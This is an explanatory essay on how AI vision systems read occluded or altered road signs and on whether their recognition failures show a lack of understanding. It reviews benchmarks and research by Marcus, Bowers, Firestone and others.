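A map can supply the speed limit when no sign is visible, and indicate which limit to expect when a sign is only partly visible. When the map and the camera disagree, neither is always the better choice, because the map may be out of date or lack a temporary limit at roadworks, and the camera may read a sign meant for a side road.

Repeated frames help to the extent that they contain new evidence. In the motorway example, the viewer initially thought 80 was 14 times as likely as 30. Suppose each frame shows a detail that is twice as likely if the hidden digit is a 3. If the frames are independent, the odds of 30 against 80 after n frames are:

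odds = (1 / 14) × 2ⁿ

After five frames the odds are 32 to 14 in favour of 30, making it about 2.3 times as likely as 80. However, if the same leaf hides the same strokes in every frame, the five frames provide little more evidence than one, and 80 is still about seven times as likely as 30. A system that treated the frames as independent would become more confident than the evidence justifies. Movement helps most when it changes the viewing angle enough for the leaves to cover different parts of the sign.

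*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that commercial systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. A system can therefore retain a correct reading when a lorry briefly blocks the view, but it could also retain a wrong one.

Other sensors can't replace the camera for reading signs. According to *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), lidar uses laser light to produce a set of points in space, radar measures distances and speeds, and ultrasonic sensors detect nearby objects. These measurements can reveal that something stands between the car and the sign, which is a reason to distrust the camera's reading, but they do not normally show which digit is hidden.

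Information from earlier drives can fill some of the gaps. In an on-road trial, Zhao and colleagues attached recognised signs and their rules to map positions. A clear view in winter could then supply a digit that leaves hide in summer. Zheng suggests that road authorities repeat speed limits more often, so that a car has more chances to recognise them and correct a misreading.

### Accidental damage and deliberate alteration

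Weather, age and collisions damage road signs. *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment* (2026) describes training a vision-language model to assess the condition of signs, using 706 pictures of damaged signs, 300 of them created by software, and 647 of undamaged ones. The damage includes fading, bending, graffiti, and cracked lettering that makes characters unreadable but leaves the rest of the sign clear. A car may easily detect and classify a sign with cracked lettering but be unable to read the number. If it recognised the damage, it could abstain from reading the number, and the road authority could replace the sign.

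In the best-known early example of a deliberate attack, in 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, which led an image classifier to label it a speed-limit sign. People could still recognise the stop sign. The classifier was a small research network, so the experiment does not show how a current car would respond.

Gupta and Passerone's survey covers alterations that use printed patterns, light, shadow or electronic displays, some of which people would hardly notice. It also covers attacks on systems that combine cameras with lidar, so adding a sensor does not automatically solve the problem. But fooling a classifier in an experiment is easier than fooling a car on the road. For example, if a car stores the signs it detects, hiding a sign must work for the whole time the car could detect it, because a single correct detection may defeat the attack.

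Accidental and deliberate changes to road signs need different tests. For accidental damage, it makes sense to measure average accuracy on the kinds of damage drivers encounter. But an attacker looks for the rare alteration that works, so a system that reads 99% of faded signs may still fail on a pattern designed to defeat it.

An image may not show whether a change to a sign was deliberate. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which reflected sunlight caused a classifier to read a 30 km/h sign as 80. The experimenters had aimed the light at the sign, but glare can also fall on signs by chance. Either way, if a map gave the limit as 30, the car could detect the conflict and keep to the lower speed until it had a clearer view.

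## Whether these failures show a lack of understanding

Some critics argue that an AI vision system that misses a car behind a few leaves, or counts four legs on a five-legged dog, never understood what a car or a dog is. Yet nobody would conclude that a driver who mistakes a half-hidden 3 for an 8 on a sign does not understand speed limits. Whether the critics' conclusion follows depends largely on what "understand" means and on what causes the errors.

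### The argument from failure

Set out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who understands a kind of object, such as a bus, grasps it as a whole and not only as a collection of surface features.
2. Anyone who grasps it as a whole can recognise it in conditions that people find easy, for example when a tree hides the front wheel.
3. AI vision systems fail in such conditions.
4. AI vision systems therefore do not understand the object.

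The conclusion follows if the first three steps are true and "understand" keeps the same meaning throughout. But people on both sides use the word in different senses:

- Reliable use: the system gives correct answers about buses in a wide range of conditions, including some that were absent from its training.
- Whole-object knowledge: the system has an internal model of a bus, including its parts, their arrangement and what probably lies behind the tree, and uses that model to answer.
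- Human-like processing: the system reaches its answers in much the same way as people do.

A system can have whole-object knowledge without using it reliably or perceiving objects as people do. For example, a robot that builds an accurate model of a bus from laser measurements would have some whole-object knowledge, although people don't perceive buses this way. Step 1 concerns whole-object knowledge, but most benchmarks measure whether a system uses that knowledge reliably, so a low score supports the conclusion only with further argument. None of the experiments in this dispute tests whether a system has conscious experience.

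### Marcus, Robbins and Bowers

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that these failures do show a lack of understanding in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, a March 2026 blog post about Asadi and colleagues' work on mirage reasoning. A model had come top on a chest X-ray benchmark without receiving any X-rays, and Marcus took this to mean that something was "deeply wrong". He wrote that this technology is not artificial general intelligence, meaning a system as capable as people across the full range of tasks. He expects jobs that require visual understanding, such as architect or film editor, to be safe until "entirely new techniques" arrive. He is also doubtful about household robots, writing that a humanoid robot that can't understand the visual world is "just a demo".

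His evidence concerns models that succeed without a picture. That success doesn't show what the models do when they have the picture, and step 3 depends on evidence that models fail when they have one.

Arryn Robbins, a University of Richmond professor who speaks for a group of perception researchers, starts *AI's vision problem* with a photograph of a hairless Sphynx cat. People easily recognise the cat, but many AI systems might call it an elephant because they rely on the texture of its skin. A system that relied on shape might still confuse the cat with a tiger, a more sensible mistake. Similarly, an AI system might group a vandalised stop sign with billboards and advertisements.

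Robbins's explanation is that people relate each object to other things they know. They see a mug as similar to a glass because people drink from both, but when packing a box they group it by size instead. A classifier trained only to produce correct labels can succeed without learning any of this. Robbins writes that the systems differ from people "not because they are machines, but because of how narrowly they are trained", and therefore thinks the problem may be solvable, for instance by training models on people's judgements of which two of three objects are more alike. This explanation fits image classifiers better than vision-language models, which also learn from text about what mugs are for.

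The most detailed criticism comes from Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*. Many neuroscientists had described deep neural networks as the best available models of human vision, because the networks classify photographs accurately and predict people's errors and brain activity better than other models. Bowers and colleagues reply that these networks "account for almost no results from psychological research".

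Bowers and colleagues object mainly to how researchers score the networks. Brain-Score, a widely used set of benchmarks, includes recordings from two macaques that saw thousands of pictures of objects in different sizes, positions and orientations. Each network receives one number for how well it predicts the recordings overall, so the score cannot show whether the network handles size or orientation as the monkeys do. Brain-Score also averages over the photographs and line drawings in a dataset from Geirhos and colleagues, although these were chosen to test the role of shape. In many such datasets, faces share colour and texture as well as shape, and a network could predict the responses from any of these. Bowers and colleagues instead want controlled experiments that change one feature at a time, as the silhouette experiments did.

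This is a strong argument against inferring human-like processing from good predictions. It does not establish a lack of understanding in the other two senses, and Bowers and colleagues conclude only that the networks are poor models of human object recognition. To get from there to step 4, a critic must add that the human way of understanding objects is the only one. Bowers and colleagues also acknowledge that the psychological models they prefer typically cannot identify objects in natural photographs, so explaining human vision and recognising objects are separate achievements. The journal printed the article with about 45 pages of commentaries from other researchers, followed by a response.

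### Performance and competence

Step 2 holds only if a system with the right knowledge will show it. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that this is often false. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction to explain how people can know their language perfectly well and still stumble over long sentences because their memory is limited.

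Psychologists rely on the distinction when they study babies and animals, which cannot explain what they know. Babies drop their favourite toys because they control their hands poorly, not because they know nothing about gravity. When experimenters show them an object floating in mid-air, they stare at it longer than at a supported one, as though surprised. A fairer test can also strengthen the case that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never its grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

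Firestone proposes three ways of making comparisons between people and machines equally fair, each with a case in which it changed the interpretation:

| Change to the test | Apparent difference | Result of the fairer test |
|---|---|---|
| Give the machine human limits | Changes too small for people to see can alter a network's label | To fool networks that viewed a cat through a model of the retina, the changes had to add dog-like features, and people who glimpsed the picture also answered "dog" |
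| Give people the machine's limits | Networks label meaningless patterns as familiar things, such as a crossword puzzle | People who had to choose from the network's labels agreed with it more often than chance |
| Adapt the task to each | As a visible patch shrinks, people's recognition collapses suddenly and networks' declines gradually | With patches chosen to suit the networks, their recognition collapsed suddenly too |

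For the same reason, some of the failures described earlier are weaker evidence of a lack of understanding, such as the crossword-puzzle labels and GPT-5's failure to abstain in TRAPSBench before the instructions mentioned that it could. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), comparisons between people and models are also uneven when only the people get instructions and practice trials.

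Step 2 is therefore plausible only with a qualification: a system that grasps an object will recognise it in easy conditions unless something unrelated to that grasp gets in the way. With the qualification, a failure becomes evidence of varying strength instead of proof. Bayes' rule gives the strength:

odds against understanding after a failure = odds before × P(failure | no understanding) / P(failure | understanding)

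Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system without whole-object knowledge fails a test 60% of the time and a system with it fails 10% of the time. A single failure then multiplies the odds that a system lacks this knowledge by 6. If a confusing answer format raises the two failure rates to 80% and 50%, a failure multiplies those odds by only 1.6.

A defender of AI could misuse this argument by blaming every failure on some constraint. To test such a claim, researchers can identify the constraint, remove it and test again, as they did with the babies and the chimpanzee. Firestone describes a failure that remained even when the comparison was fair. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks on simple abstract drawings. The networks easily learned to judge whether two shapes touched, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. Human eyesight gave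 people no advantage, and people and networks chose between the same two answers. Firestone concludes that the difference lies in underlying ability and not just performance, at least for the networks tested by 2020.

Testers can also overestimate how well people perform. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an exaggerated view of human competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a related mistake, anthropocentric bias, which includes dismissing a model's ability because the model does not exercise it as people do. Step 2 refers to conditions that people find easy, but testers have not always checked whether people do find them easy. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, people with unlimited time still got about one in five two-choice questions wrong.

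### How many of the failures remain

Step 3 is a claim about particular systems at a particular time. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, tested nine models released between 2017 and 2025 on 200 images. Half were photographs from an ordinary collection, and half were film stills chosen for their complicated social situations. One still shows a boy laughing and yelping as a nurse vaccinates him. The 2017 model described it as "A young boy wearing a baseball hat and a man", while a 2024 model recognised the injection and the boy's reaction.

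For each image, 20 people wrote descriptions, and 50 others chose the best one as the standard. The four older models' descriptions of the film stills were less similar to the standard than the worst human descriptions. Those from the five newer models, which range from GPT-4 to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, came close to the best human descriptions. The newer models did about as well on 100 unpublished images, so they had not simply memorised the films.

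Murlidaran and Eckstein also counted five types of error. Four had almost disappeared in the newer models: overlooking relevant objects, misidentifying them, inventing objects, and recognising objects but leaving them out. The fifth was relying on different parts of an image than people do. To test for this, the researchers covered about a third of each image, in three different places, and measured how much the description changed. The newer models still made this error in some images. It harmed the descriptions least, which suggests that a model can reach a similar description from different evidence.

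The improvement is real, but the method probably makes it look a little clearer than it was. Software from Google and OpenAI measured how similar the descriptions were, and the researchers checked those measurements against human ratings for only three of the older models. They also looked for errors in the older models by examining the object detector's output, but in the newer ones by asking follow-up questions, such as whether there was an object in a certain person's hands. Those questions could help a model find what it had missed. A one-sentence summary also requires much less detail than counting legs or reading a covered digit. Murlidaran and Eckstein warn against concluding that models have reached human level on all perceptual tasks.

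A harder test shows progress too. For *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked students on an AI course in October 2025 for questions that seemed easy for people but that leading models got wrong. After cleaning, 235 questions remained, about 43 of which required a text answer about an image. Each model attempted each of these image questions four times.

| Model | Average accuracy on image questions | Right at least once in four attempts |
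|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.0% | 44.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.9% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.0% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.1% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.7% | 74.4% |

The students picked questions that models of autumn 2025 had failed, which put those models at a disadvantage, so some of the later gain would have appeared even without better vision. Each average is also uncertain by six or seven points either way because there are so few images. Still, a rise of 31 points within one model family is hard to explain by selection alone. The gap between the two columns also matters for judging competence, because a model that is right on one attempt and wrong on the next may have some of the relevant ability but use it unreliably, or it may have guessed.

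Still, no model averaged more than 57% on the 21 questions that involved counting things in a picture, or more than 42% on the six about recognising attributes and patterns. Santelmo and colleagues did not test people, so nobody knows how easy people would find the questions. They also did not test any GPT-6 or Gemini 4 model.

The third piece of evidence comes from networks that learn from several views of a scene. Bonnen and colleagues showed people and networks three pictures, two of the same object from different angles and one of a different object, and asked which was the odd one out. The objects included chairs and cars as well as abstract shapes that have no name. On a scale where 0 is the score expected from guessing and 100 is a perfect score, the best network, VGGT, scored 83.0 and people scored 78.9, a difference small enough to be due to chance. VGGT had no training on the task,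 while the people had six practice trials with feedback.

VGGT takes its input from DINOv2, an image encoder trained on single pictures, which scored only 28.5 by itself. Learning to relate several views of a scene therefore seems to explain VGGT's higher score. But part of the gap may come from how the researchers obtained the answers, because they compared DINOv2's representations directly but used VGGT's estimate of how well two pictures matched. Three other multi-view networks fell short of people, so training on several views does not guarantee human-level performance.

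The same pictures were also hard for both VGGT and people. People were right on 63.0% of the trials where VGGT was least confident and 92.5% of those where it was most confident. They also took about a second longer on trials where its answer settled only in the later layers. Bonnen and colleagues caution that these patterns may reflect how hard each trial is for any observer rather than a shared method. People, unlike the network, move their eyes between the pictures.

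This result directly addresses part of the critics' case, since Bonnen and colleagues cite Bowers and colleagues' article for the claim that earlier models had not reached human-level 3D perception. It shows that a network can acquire detailed knowledge of whole shapes, including unfamiliar ones, from general training with no built-in geometry. But VGGT only estimates depth and camera positions. It cannot identify what a chair is for, and it has nothing like Robbins's web of knowledge about mugs.

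This progress is a problem for anyone who took the older failures as evidence that vision systems lack understanding. If the failures did show that, the newer systems that avoid them have presumably gained some understanding. Anyone who denies this gain has to accept that the failures were weak evidence in the first place. The same argument can still be made from failures that persist. In October 2026, the best of the nine models tested on MissingBench-Verified still overlooked about three in ten missing parts in clear photographs of everyday objects.

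### Where the errors arise

Even a failure in fair and easy conditions can have several causes. Someone who cannot say where a moth lives may not have recognised the moth, may never have learned its range, or may know the range and fail to recall it. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, built a procedure to separate these cases. The questions were about facts that a picture does not show. After removing every question that any of their four models could answer with a blank white image in place of the picture, they had questions on 4,863 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings and 2,116 of animals and plants.

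For each picture and question, they put a model through a series of checks:

1. They asked whether the picture showed the right thing, such as a pale tussock moth, and then asked about three wrong ones of the same general kind. The model passed only with one "yes" and three "no"s, which random answers would produce about 6% of the time.
2. If the model passed, they asked the original question, such as where the insect is native to.
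3. If the answer was wrong, they asked again with the name in the question and the picture still available. A correct answer now meant that the model knew the fact but had not retrieved it from the picture. Another wrong answer suggested that it did not know the fact.

In a separate check, the researchers took pictures that a model had recognised and degraded them step by step with blur, noise, compression and lower resolution until the model no longer recognised them. This gave examples of failures caused by poor visual evidence. The table excludes these artificial cases and shows the range across the four models (Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-11B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B).

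| Outcome | Animals and plants | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise the subject | 6–26% | 9–23% |
| Recognised it, but wrong even when the question named it | 51–64% | 37–38% |
| Recognised it, and right only when the question named it | 13–21% | 14–21% |
| Right the first time | At most 21% | At most 35% |

Every model made more than twice as many errors after recognizing the subject of an image as it did in recognizing it. The two kinds of error can be hard to tell apart from the wrong answers alone. The largest group of errors involved missing facts, and a model that doesn't know a moth's native range may still see the moth correctly. The proportions would be different for questions about the picture itself, such as those involving covered digits or missing handlebars.

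The cases in the third row of the table are the most interesting for the dispute. The model could confirm who or what was in the picture and could answer the question about a named subject, but it did not combine the two. Vo and colleagues cite two earlier studies that traced this failure to the language model identifying the subject only in its later layers, too late for the layers that retrieve facts. Asking the model to name the subject first improves its answers.

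The researchers then trained linear probes and small networks to predict each outcome from a model's internal activity before it began to answer. They scored the predictions from 0 to 100 with a measure for which random guessing does not have a fixed score:

| Prediction | Best average score | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model recognises the subject | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Whether a recognition failure came from a degraded image or an unfamiliar subject | 97.0 | 31.4 |
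| Whether the model will answer correctly after recognising the subject | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Whether it lacks the fact or fails to retrieve it | 53.5 | 49.8 |

Activity at the last image token worked best for the first two predictions, and activity at the end of the prompt for the others. The near-perfect score for degraded images may be partly artificial, because a probe could succeed by detecting the added blur and noise. The last prediction was barely better than guessing, so internal activity gave little indication of whether the model lacked a fact or only failed to access it.

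Vo and colleagues used the predictions to choose a remedy for each question. Depending on the remedy, GPT-5 repaired the image, identified the subject, put the subject's name into the question or supplied relevant facts. The original model then tried again, and its accuracy rose by 31 to 39 points. Most of this gain is not evidence of ability the model already had, because the largest part usually came from facts GPT-5 supplied. The gain from putting the subject's name into the question is better evidence, because the original model identified the subject itself and GPT-5 only reworded the question.

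Vo and colleagues point out that the categories are practical and don't identify causes. A model might recognize the moth well enough to pass the yes/no check but not well enough to retrieve facts about that species. They also acknowledge that their artificial damage may not represent natural problems such as occlusion. The method could still be useful for a road sign covered by leaves. A tester could ask separately whether the model detects the leaves, which digits it identifies as possible, and what it would do at each possible speed limit.

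### The verbalization bottleneck

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general explanation for errors about the picture itself. Its 388 questions need little language or knowledge, such as following a line through a tangle, finding the piece that fits a gap or counting the blocks in a pile. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. At the highest reasoning settings, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, while GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%.

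The paper says even three-year-olds can solve these tasks effortlessly, which goes beyond its evidence. The comparison with children used only 20 questions and 80 children, in four age groups from one school. Gemini 3 Pro scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 points below the six-year-olds. Most other models did score well below the three-year-olds.

Chen and colleagues inferred a "verbalization bottleneck" from the models' written reasoning. In their account, a model turns the picture into language-like representations before reasoning about it and loses whatever words cannot express. These representations can capture "a red car on a road" but not the exact curve of an edge. When Gemini 3 Pro had to choose a piece to fill a jigsaw-like gap, it described the candidates as having a "shoulder" or a "narrow neck" and chose the wrong one, whereas a person would compare the outlines directly.

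If this is right, the models fail somewhere between seeing and answering, and the problem would affect geometry much more than naming. That fits the neuropsychological tests, in which models named objects easily but struggled to compare line lengths. It also fits a training experiment in which rewarding Qwen3-VL-8B for correct answers to 1,400 similar questions raised its score from 13.1% to 17.9%, while its score for tracking lines and paths fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the training mainly improved reasoning in words, which helps little with following a line.

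Other results from the same paper are harder to explain this way. If words were the main obstacle, models that answer by drawing should do better on mazes. Chen and colleagues tested three image generators on 280 of the questions, adapted so that the answer was a mark or a path on the picture. The best averaged 18.3%, and none solved a single maze or traced a single line correctly. The generators may have had other weaknesses, but drawing alone did not remove the problem. On one kind of line puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3%, GPT-5.2 scored 55.6% and eight of the 12 main models scored zero. All of these models answer in text, so failure on these puzzles cannot be an unavoidable result of answering in words.

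The word "verbalization" may also be misleading, because image tokens can carry details that no word describes. Maheshwari and colleagues found signs that one small model lost spatial information when it merged those tokens, before any reasoning in words. Models could lose information both when they merge tokens and when they reason in words. Finer tokens would help with the first loss, and ways of reasoning with images would help with the second.

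### Information that a model encodes but does not use

Several experiments suggest that a model's internal activity contains information missing from its answers. Probes of this activity could separate unanswerable clips from answerable ones in TRAPSBench, and edited photographs from originals in MissingBench-Verified, even for a model that usually answered as if nothing were wrong. Defenders of the models can argue that poor performance hides their competence, but critics can reply that information a system doesn't use isn't part of its understanding.

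By itself, a successful probe is weak evidence of understanding. A powerful enough program could tell from a photograph's raw pixels whether a bicycle has handlebars, but nobody would say the image file understands bicycles. A linear probe is deliberately simple, so its success does show that the network has put the information into a convenient form, but not that the network uses it.

Information in a model is stronger evidence of understanding if the model can use it under some ordinary conditions. In TRAPSBench, GPT-5 could do so after a change of instructions, so its earlier failures look like limits on performance. The same change did not help Qwen3-VL-8B on occluded clips, and researchers shifted its behaviour only by directly altering its internal activity. This shows that the information can influence the model's output, but not that the model uses it without that intervention.

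The answer also depends on what understanding means. If it means reliable use, information that a system encodes but does not use is no evidence of understanding. A car that encodes "the digit is hidden" and still reports 80 is as dangerous as one that never detected the leaves. If understanding means whole-object knowledge, unused information is some evidence of it, but this sense also requires the system to use its model of the object, and people usually expect someone who understands a thing to connect what they know about it. A model that recognises a face and knows the person's birth year, but cannot give the birth year of "this actor", has failed to connect the two.

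### Why passing a test does not establish understanding

The argument from success has the same structure and weakness as the argument from failure. A correct answer is evidence of understanding only to the extent that a system without understanding would probably have got it wrong. In the invented example, a system with whole-object knowledge passes 90% of the time and one without it passes 40% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds that a system has this knowledge by 2.25. If the wording of the questions reveals many of the answers, and a system without the knowledge passes 80% of the time, a pass multiplies those odds by only about 1.1.

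Marcus's evidence is strongest on this point. The chest X-ray benchmark could not distinguish skill at reading X-rays from skill at guessing the usual answers to such questions. VI-Probe found a similar problem even when the pictures were provided. GPT-5 scored high on famous illusions, but its score fell sharply on the altered versions.

Bowers and colleagues' objection to averages also applies here, because a single score does not show which features a network used. Even though VGGT matches people in accuracy, difficulty and timing, it could still be using different methods. A pass is more convincing evidence of understanding when the tester has ruled out other ways of passing one by one, and when the same system also passes tests that have little in common except the object.

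### Findings that would move each side

Some results should change minds, provided that each side says beforehand what it means by understanding.

| Finding | Who should reconsider | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| One model recognises objects from silhouettes, from fragments and behind leaves as well as people do, without training on such images, and notices when the parts are in the wrong places | Critics who deny whole-object knowledge | Human-level results on separate tasks, from different networks |
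| Current models keep failing on new images after testers have matched resolution, instructions and answer format to those for people | Defenders who blame the tests | Missing parts in photographs, though the annotators knew that some pictures had been edited |
| Probes for a missing part fail once both sets of pictures contain traces of editing | Defenders who think the models detect the absence but do not report it | No such test yet |
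| One network reproduces people's results across many controlled experiments on vision | Bowers and colleagues | A close match on one 3D task |

Robbins's position is the easiest to test because it implies that broader training will make models' mistakes more like people's. The mistakes of Coggan and Tong's networks did become more like people's after training with realistic occluders. Marcus's prediction is harder to test because he does not define "entirely new techniques". VGGT, for example, is an ordinary transformer trained on an unusual kind of data, and the two sides could disagree about whether that is a new technique or an old one with better training.
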